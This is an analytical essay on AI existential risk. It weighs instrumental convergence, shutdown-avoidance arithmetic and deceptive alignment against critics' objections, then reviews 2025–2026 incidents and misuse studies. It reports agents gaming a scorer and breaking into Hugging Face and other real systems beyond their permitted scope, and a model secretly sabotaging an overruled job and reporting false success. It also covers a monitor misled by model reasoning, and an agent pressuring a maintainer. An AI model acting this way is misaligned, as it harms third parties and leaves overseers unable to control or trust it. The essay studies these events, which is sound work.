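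Developers could change the values the system assigns to outcomes instead of the odds. The system would leave the switch alone if it gave discovery a penalty of more than 3, three times the value of the task. The same would happen if it gave disabling the switch a penalty of more than 0.15, whether or not anyone noticed. The second approach is safer, because a penalty for discovery also gives the system a reason to hide better. But developers would have to instill the penalty for disabling the switch through training, with all its faults.

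The calculation applies to a system that predicts outcomes, compares them and values only its task. It doesn't show how closely real agents resemble such a system, but the incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence.

An AI could use harmful means to reach a goal without anger, pride or a wish to rule. Karnofsky gives the example of a user asking an assistant with a web browser and access to a bank account to buy a great television at a great price. Deceiving a seller or breaking into a shop's computer could help the assistant do this, just as sacrificing a knight can help a chess player reach checkmate. Karnofsky does not predict that assistants will behave this way when buying televisions, since companies would probably notice and stop it.

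Philosophers have challenged some of the supposedly universal means. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. A woman who stops wanting to be a pianist makes no mistake when she then stops practising, and an AI might likewise give up a goal and still be rational. If that is right, an AI might have less reason to resist retraining, but it would still have a reason to avoid being shut down while it had the goal.

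### How a system could gain control

Disabling one switch takes far less power than controlling a society. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems might gain that much power. They might become far better than any person at things that bring power, such as inventing weapons or running misinformation campaigns. Because software is easy to copy, they might become numerous enough to take over by cooperating. Or people might give them power because the systems do useful work with it, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

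In a blog post, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI escape human control. He observes that a genius in a prison cell doesn't get out just because the guard is less clever. Huemer expects people to give themselves starting advantages over AI that no amount of intelligence could overcome. The comparison works as long as people keep AI confined, but companies are doing close to the opposite when they sell agents with access to email, bank accounts and computer networks.

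Some people might release a dangerous system because they don't believe the warnings, and others because competition pushes them to hurry. Bales and colleagues add another reason, deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after release. The switch calculation shows why that could happen. If the chance of discovery is 40 percent during testing and 5 percent afterwards, the system does best by leaving the switch alone until release. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good behaviour later.

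### Huemer's objection about desires

Huemer mainly objects that the usual extinction stories require an AI with literal desires, and he sees no reason to think that current methods produce any. A chatbot multiplies and adds numbers, and a person who did the same calculations by hand could produce its answers without understanding them, so Huemer concludes that the computer doesn't understand them either. He argues that an AI without desires could kill everyone only by malfunctioning, but exterminating humanity would take a very complicated plan, with a countermeasure for everything people would do to survive. He thinks the weights that do best in training are highly unlikely to be among the tiny number that lead to such a plan. As an example of a malfunction, he cites the Uber crash, in which the car failed to brake but did not swerve to follow its victim.

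Huemer is right about malfunctions. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one that works. A system that picks at random would succeed once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. A system that finds the right option nine times out of ten would succeed about 12 percent of the time. A chess program also follows a narrow path when it beats a grandmaster, and its wins aren't due to luck. As a reader commented on Huemer's post, the program doesn't need desires in his sense to do this.

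Huemer could still reply that training never rewards killing people, so even a good planner would have lethal aims only by coincidence. The answer to this stronger version of his objection is instrumental convergence, the idea that a harmless aim can give a planner reasons to push people aside. If that idea is wrong, Huemer's objection largely succeeds.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer a reply that does not depend on convergence. They argue that humans can flourish only under very specific conditions, so most goals that take no account of us would be bad for us. They compare a misaligned superhuman AI to extraterrestrials heading for Earth with unknown intentions and the power to enslave or destroy humanity, a situation nobody would find acceptable. The comparison is a good reason for caution but a poor basis for estimating the risk, because developers at least try to choose an AI's goals,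 whereas humans would have had no part in shaping the extraterrestrials' goals.

Huemer also argues that if people ever created machines with real desires, they would probably make them benevolent. That assumes training can instill the intended goal, which is disputed. He adds that humans are vastly more intelligent than ants but have never tried to exterminate them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the opposite point, that people threaten ant colonies simply because their goals conflict with the ants' goals. Both observations are true, since builders destroy anthills without hating ants, and ants survive where nobody is building. How much harm an indifferent superintelligence did to humans would depend on how much of the world it had a use for.

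Huemer accepts that even a small chance of extinction justifies work on safety, although he considers evil or deranged humans the biggest threat to human survival.

### Sharadin on extreme and moderate power

Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that an AI could have any goal, but he disputes the claim that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. On the usual view, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this leaves open what that probability should be compared with.

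Sharadin always names the alternative an action is compared with. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if and only if P(*G* | *A*) > P(*G* | *B*). The alternative can't always be doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job only if he doesn't pester the department. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make him more likely to get the job than doing nothing would.

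How alarming a reason is depends partly on how often the agent will face the choice it applies to. Almost whatever a man wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but this should not worry his neighbours, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Similarly, nearly every goal favours extreme resources over none at all, but an AI would seldom face that choice, and people could make it rarer by ensuring that every AI has moderate resources. It would be more dangerous if nearly every goal favoured extreme resources over moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is plainly false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars gives him no better chance of getting it than one dollar does. He also considers judging whether an action promotes a goal by how closely it makes the world match that goal, and finds that this doesn't support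 the frightening conclusion either.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that open-ended goals are different from buying gum, because an AI that tries to maximise something can nearly always get more of it with more resources. They also question whether the drawbacks of seeking power would deter the AI, since a sufficiently superior one might find it easy to overpower humanity. The AI also wouldn't have to choose between seeking power and doing its job directly, just as people drink water, which may matter most for staying alive, and still look after their health in other ways.

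Sharadin answers the first reply by saying that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work whatever an AI's goals were, and that anyone who relies on open-ended goals has given up that generality. He is right, so the argument needs evidence about the goals AI systems will actually have. The commercial appeal of open-ended tasks is only a first piece of that evidence.

Sharadin's objection is weaker in the switch example. Suppose the AI's goal is to buy the gum, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone switches it off on the way to the shop. Disabling the switch raises the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.95. This promotes the goal by Sharadin's own definition, and the AI actually faces the alternative of leaving the switch alone. A very modest goal can therefore give an AI a reason to resist shutdown without giving it any reason to conquer the world. Resistance to shutdown may be common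 among goal-directed systems even if few of them pursue extreme power.

### Habits instead of a single goal

Another objection is that trained systems may not maximise anything. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, but the system need not come to pursue the reward itself. It may instead learn many habits that different situations trigger and that often compete, much as a person's quick, unreflective decisions do. Such a system might never pursue one goal without limit. The Claude models fit this picture to some extent, since changing only the AI's name in a scene changed how often the model misbehaved, which would be odd if one fixed goal were responsible.

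Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system trained this way can still learn to plan. The training method specifies how the weights change, but not what the finished network does with them. Planning is a very flexible way to handle unfamiliar tasks, so they expect any AI with general abilities to be capable of it. An AI that can plan can also work out that power is useful.

Some people think an AI's habits could be dangerous even if it doesn't plan. Training keeps the habits that help a system succeed, and gaining power often helps. People who hold this view cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seeking power is the best policy for most mathematically possible reward functions, or rules that assign a score to each outcome. Developers choose from a tiny and unusual part of that range, so the result is weaker evidence about real systems than it appears.

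Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems that rely on habits or have closed-ended goals may be less likely to take extreme measures than people often assume, though they say this still needs testing in complex environments. If this is true, a misaligned AI could be a nuisance, or even cause serious accidents, without being likely to attempt a takeover.

### Physical limits and chances to intervene

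In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, but doubt that it could destroy humanity. They point out that AI depends on people to mine and ship metals, make chips, build power stations and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and preserve humanity, which makes cooperation much likelier than conflict. Extinction would become a realistic threat only after somebody had automated the whole supply chain. That would take a long time because robots are improving far more slowly than software, and each major step would give people an opportunity to intervene. Governments could also refuse to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

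This argument is common enough that *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), in the journal Ethics and Information Technology, treats it as one of three standard objections, under the name "Checkpoints for Intervention". It is a strong argument against sudden extinction, because an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity.

An AI's dependence on people would do much less to prevent a takeover. Slave owners also depended on the people they controlled. An AI that needed miners and engineers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it. They propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies now do against phishing. This might help, but human fraudsters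 still succeed at phishing, and an AI could be better at manipulation than they are.

A checkpoint also works only if people notice they have reached it and are willing to stop. Karnofsky compares the danger to a military coup, which is hard to observe in advance because those involved hide it. He expects some warning signs but thinks they could be ambiguous and arrive while companies are racing one another. Automation may also lack obvious milestones. A mining company that replaces its last dispatcher with software would see the change as a saving in wages, not as a decision about the future of humanity. Richards and colleagues usefully identify where people could step in, but they give little reason to believe that people will do so.

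### The premises that remain unproven

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument from convergence credible but not established, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Human-IST (2026), a research group at the University of Fribourg, is more critical. It reviewed writing on existential risk from AI and found that speculative and humanlike conceptions of AI prevail, while work on infrastructure, corporate power and politics is scarce. That is a fair warning about the literature, but an argument about expected values isn't false just because others have presented it in speculative or humanlike terms.

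Some premises are much better supported than others. Developers build goal-directed agents, training sometimes gives them the wrong goal, and there is little reason to think that intelligence must bring goodwill. But nobody has shown that training will give advanced systems open-ended goals, that such systems will pursue those goals consistently enough to seek great power, or that they could take control despite human resistance.

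Two careful people who differ only moderately on each of these five premises can differ by a factor of ten on the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the probability of the conclusion is about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the argument into steps like these, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, according to Bales and colleagues.

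Multiplying in this way can also understate the danger, because it counts only one route to disaster. Bales and colleagues mention that humans might deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power, in which case the argument would not need convergence. That case would begin as misuse and could end with an AI that its owner can't stop.

The most useful evidence would come from agents with ordinary tasks and a real opportunity to get around human control. An agent that disabled its monitoring just to finish a programming task would support the claim about convergent means, whatever caused the behaviour. It would count against the claim if an agent could easily have prevented a shutdown, had no sign that anyone was watching, and still let it happen.

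## What AI agents have done without being asked, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the best-known case of an AI acting against its users' wishes was the blackmail test, set in a fictional office. In 2026 agents broke into the computers of real companies while working on tasks their developers had set. These incidents are closer to the kind of evidence needed to support concern about AI's own goals. But the tasks were unusual, because the agents had been told to attack software and the usual safeguards were off so that developers could see how well they did it.

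### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that stores AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its staff used, could attack software. It gave them the tasks in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. Each agent was to work alone and without internet access.

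Two researchers from METR, which independently tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

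The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an account and a workspace belonging to customers of two other services. Agents broke into OpenAI's own internal systems as well and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

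The trouble started with tasks that are probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as any given solved one.

Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags, without attacking anyone.

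The two investigations differ on what the agents hoped to find, though either way the agents wanted a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators used an AI system to read the reasoning of 100 agents, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89.

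These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the agents often noted in it that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

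Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because most never found the board.

The attack was the AI's own doing under the two-question test. An AI that did only what OpenAI's testers wanted would have left Hugging Face alone, and the testers meant no harm. OpenAI accepts this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company still bears much of the blame. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. Heavy traffic from the agents then crashed a shared service on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing three days later.

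### What training had taught the agents

OpenAI traced the behaviour to several things that training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Over the training runs that led to the research model, agents cheated like this more often, and they also probed the surrounding computer systems more often for unintended tools. OpenAI described the model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led them to cooperate through channels they were never meant to use.

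An experiment by Anthropic supports the explanation about cheating. Researchers ran nine models in a simplified simulation of the attack. Eight were production models, and none of them ever attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating, carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. As with the boat-racing AI, training rewarded a proxy and the system got better at the proxy, but the results were far more serious.

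The outside investigation can't confirm OpenAI's account of the causes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company under an agreement that didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They couldn't run the research model, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, though these systems were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

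### Anthropic's four break-ins

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In August it found a fourth case, from January. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. Each time, the model had to find a flag at a fictional company and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

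The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into a system that had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task after losing access to its target. It had no way to do so, and it broke into other people's machines.
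- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely check new software.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning often described the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in a later assessment, and now thinks it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. It identified two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

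The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1 percent of the time.

Researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went outside its permitted area in about 45 percent of replays with or without the signs. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do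 so.

Missing information explains Opus 4.7's conduct better than Mythos 5's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so it had largely made a careless mistake. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong hints and stopped only when the facts left no room for doubt. Because one plain sentence could stop it, Mythos 5 was hardly determined to escape, but an agent that has to be told so plainly will do harm whenever nobody is there to tell it.

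Even clear instructions became less effective after a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its context, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

All four incidents were the AI's own doing by the two-question test, since the testers wanted an attack on a fictional company and meant no harm to anyone else. The models reached real systems because of the configuration error, but that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going once the evidence had piled up. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

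Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the model's conduct, but it now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed. The decision is a small example of how commercial appeal can work against safety, even at a company that tests for it.

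Newer models behaved better in 150 simulated runs designed to tempt them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. The two newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

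Most of what is known about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access. Two METR publications from the autumn do not provide independent evidence about the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in research is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

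### Government tests and invented workplaces

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Its testers presumably meant well, so the actions again seem to be the AI's own doing. The count alone doesn't show how serious the actions were or what the agents were trying to achieve. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts of an incident the institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5.

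The summer 2026 case studies by Lynch and colleagues harmed nobody, because the workplaces and people were invented. The studies are still informative because some of the agents worked against their assigned tasks rather than pursuing them too hard.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a project at Google DeepMind. The team plans to alter how a model represents its own inner states. Gemini has objected that this would remove the model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it. In the clearest transcript, Gemini secretly changed the job so that the alteration had no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the lead asked precise questions.

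Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Of the eleven other models given the scenario, only Kimi K2.6 interfered in secret, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the job without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

An obedient agent would have run the job as approved, and the team meant no harm, so the sabotage was the AI's own doing. This is the clearest example here of an AI pursuing an aim that competes with its assigned task. Yet the researchers had supplied much of that aim. They had put Gemini's earlier objections in the project's files, and after finding them, Gemini may have continued the dissenting role they had written for it. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, but secret sabotage was about as common in the other eight, so that suspicion alone doesn't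 explain it.

Another scenario supports the opposite answer, that human misuse is the stronger reason for concern. Marcus, the founder of a failing company, asks an agent running GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money is left. The figure he supplies hides a $35,000 payment to himself. In one transcript, the agent sent 11 notices with that figure, drafted an evasive reply to an investor and removed the payment from the records, though it refused to falsify board minutes. This was misuse because Marcus only needed the agent to obey him.

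In a different run, the same model sent the notices, then found clearer evidence of fraud and passed it to a lawyer. It later warned the investors, even though Marcus had told it to stop. By the definition used here, the agent was misaligned when it disobeyed him, although this protected his victims. An AI that acts against its user isn't always more dangerous than one that obeys. But few employers would want an agent that decides for itself when to send out their files, since it could be wrong about fraud.

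In the two remaining case studies, agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later and coached people to disclose confidential information. Lynch and colleagues tailored some scenario details to particular models, so the rates don't show which model is safest.

### Lasting aims or overpursued tasks

In the real break-ins, the agents mostly went too far in pursuing a task, trying to find a flag or get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues found agents tampering with the records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, always in small trials. The agents' reasoning about this tampering concerned the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Searches found only rare and weak signs of agents hiding things from humans, but they could have missed well-hidden deception.

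The agents also sought some of the means that the argument from objectives predicts. The investigators sampled 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and 66 of those agents showed a broader interest in getting access to shared systems or credentials. Nobody had told them to seek this access, and many had no clear idea how it would help. This supports the claim that different tasks can lead to the same search for resources, but the support is limited because all the tasks were hacking tasks, in which stolen credentials are an obvious tool.

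Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, usually when they believed they could no longer pass. This is evidence against a built-in drive to survive, but it fits the argument from objectives, since an agent that can't reach its goal gains nothing by continuing.

Those volunteers' help for the group is harder to explain as overpursuit. They gave up what chance they had left so that other agents might learn how to cheat, and nobody had told them to help anyone. One of them reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic. OpenAI's explanation, that training in cooperation had carried over to new situations, is plausible but unproven.

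Cooperation also made the agents' efforts last longer. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer directed hundreds of others. Each agent had a limited task, but the effort to fool the scorer outlasted many of the agents that worked on it. Short tasks are less reassuring if thousands of agents can sustain a common project.

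Whether an agent is overpursuing a task or has a lasting aim matters a good deal for how bad things could become, even though Hugging Face's servers were equally compromised either way. An agent that overpursues a task has no reason to behave well in tests just to get a chance to act later, and developers can reduce the problem by removing impossible tasks or letting agents give up. An agent with a lasting aim might hide it until the controls were weaker. None of the real incidents shows an agent doing that, so they are much better evidence for serious accidents than for a takeover.

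The difference between an assigned task and a lasting aim may narrow as agents work for longer. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. An agent told to raise a company's profits for a year would have something close to a lasting aim during that year.

### The sceptical reading

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the same events to ordinary causes. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and it switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating, and they used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, see no need to suppose that the agents also had a will of their own. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft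 until something fails, and they object to treating the failures as signs of approaching catastrophe.

The companies' own findings support much of this. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. It also found that the filters on its commercial models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

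But the argument from objectives requires only persistent steering towards an outcome, not volition, and the agents on the message board kept up such steering for days. The fact that the agents learned their tactics in training doesn't help the sceptics either, because one of the argument's premises is that training can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's account of the rewarded cheating is among the best evidence for that premise.

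The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the term both to a model that makes a bioweapon on request and to one that hacks a website against instructions. It's fair to complain that people use the term loosely, but the first case is misuse and only the second is misalignment. The essay adds that humanity has no single will for an AI to be aligned with. That is true, but it doesn't matter for the attack on Hugging Face, because neither company wanted it.

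The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This shows that the danger can be reduced, which matters for deciding what to do, but not that it will stay small. Suppose an agent without safeguards would attack outside systems in one run out of a thousand. If safeguards made attacks a hundred times rarer, ten million runs would still produce about a hundred attacks, though most everyday tasks would be far less likely to lead to one than ExploitGym was. Developers also run their most capable models internally before release, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get.

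Safeguards can also fail for the same reason as the model they monitor. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

At least one high-profile incident happened outside a test, contrary to Breakthrough Journal's claim that all of them came from tests. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintains a programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack did little harm.

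In late November 2026, the head of Keeper, a matchmaking company, published logs which he said showed Claude deleting members' skin-tone preferences from its software, although an engineer had told it to keep them. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies any secret sabotage. The evidence is weak. It comes from Keeper's own records, as summarised by a rival AI model that Keeper had asked to look for sabotage, and no outsider has verified it. If the account is right, a released AI product deleted the preferences on its own initiative. Even then, it could have been misapplying a rule about protected traits, with no intention to deceive anyone.

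## What people have done with AI and could do with it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in without anyone asking them to. Criminals and spies have deliberately used similar agents to break into other people's computers. How such people can be stopped depends mostly on how powerful they are. An AI company can close a scammer's account, and the police can arrest him. Neither measure is much use against a government that runs its own models, or against the head of an AI company, who decides what its models refuse to do.

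### Huemer's case for fearing small groups

Huemer doubts that AI will have desires of its own, but he takes human misuse of it seriously. He argues that attack is easier than defence and that AI will give many more people the means to attack. An arsonist needs only one unguarded night, while the fire brigade has to be ready every night. Most people who want to kill on a large scale have lacked the skill, and those with the skill have usually had careers and families to lose. An AI that supplied the skill would weaken that protection.

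Suppose *N* people can carry out a massacre, and each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one massacre that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *q* is one in a million and a thousand people have the ability, the chance is about 0.1 percent. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 percent. Defences that stopped nine attempts in ten would reduce that to about 10 percent, still nearly a hundred times the original figure. The numbers are invented, but they show why giving more people the ability could matter even if hardly anyone wants to use it.

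Amodei has a similar fear about biology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum essay, quotes his warning that AI could be like a "genius in everyone's pocket" who guides a beginner through making a biological weapon. He thinks attackers have the advantage because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the power that superintelligence would confer and in lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. Someone could therefore accept all of Huemer's objections to the argument from objectives and still expect a catastrophe.

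The advantage of attack over defence varies by field, however. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its customers within hours, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in software. Such a restriction can give defenders time, provided that attackers have no comparable model.

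Huemer proposes a non-proliferation treaty to keep dangerous AI from spreading. *AI and cheap weapons*, a post on LessWrong, points out that it could spread even if nobody steals or publishes a model, because more efficient algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a model with a given dangerous ability. Governments once controlled cryptography, but it became common as computing power became cheap. If the cost of training a dangerous model halved every year, a billion-dollar project would cost about a million dollars ten years later, which many private groups could afford. A treaty would then mainly delay the spread of such models. A ten-year delay would still be valuable if governments used it to improve disease surveillance and vaccine production.

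### A laboratory trial with beginners

Huemer assumes that AI can turn a person with bad intentions into a capable attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption in the largest public trial of its kind.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without human guidance in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups' tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

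The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 without AI (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and the group finished that task about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

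The tasks were much harder than expected, which made the trial too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success, so its failure to find a benefit on the main measure is weak evidence that there was none. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

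The trial supports the objection that advice alone does not give people the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and beginners may lack the knowledge to notice. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a delicate manual task by watching someone do it.

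The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and supplied materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. But it used models from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer, might have gained more from the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

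### Biology and chemistry in 2026

Anthropic states that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It "cannot make that same assurance" about its newer models, according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic is admitting uncertainty here rather than reporting that the models are dangerous, but it has responded by blocking a much wider range of biological questions.

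Its tests also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Giving a little help in a test is far from producing a working weapon, but the models should have refused.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of its five biology cases involve trained researchers with links to a state, so the cases look quite unlike Huemer's small groups of killers.

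In one case, somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A safety filter blocked the request. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military research institute, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026). In another case, a researcher who had concealed their location exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu research that could produce a more dangerous virus. The filters blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help with analysis and planning.

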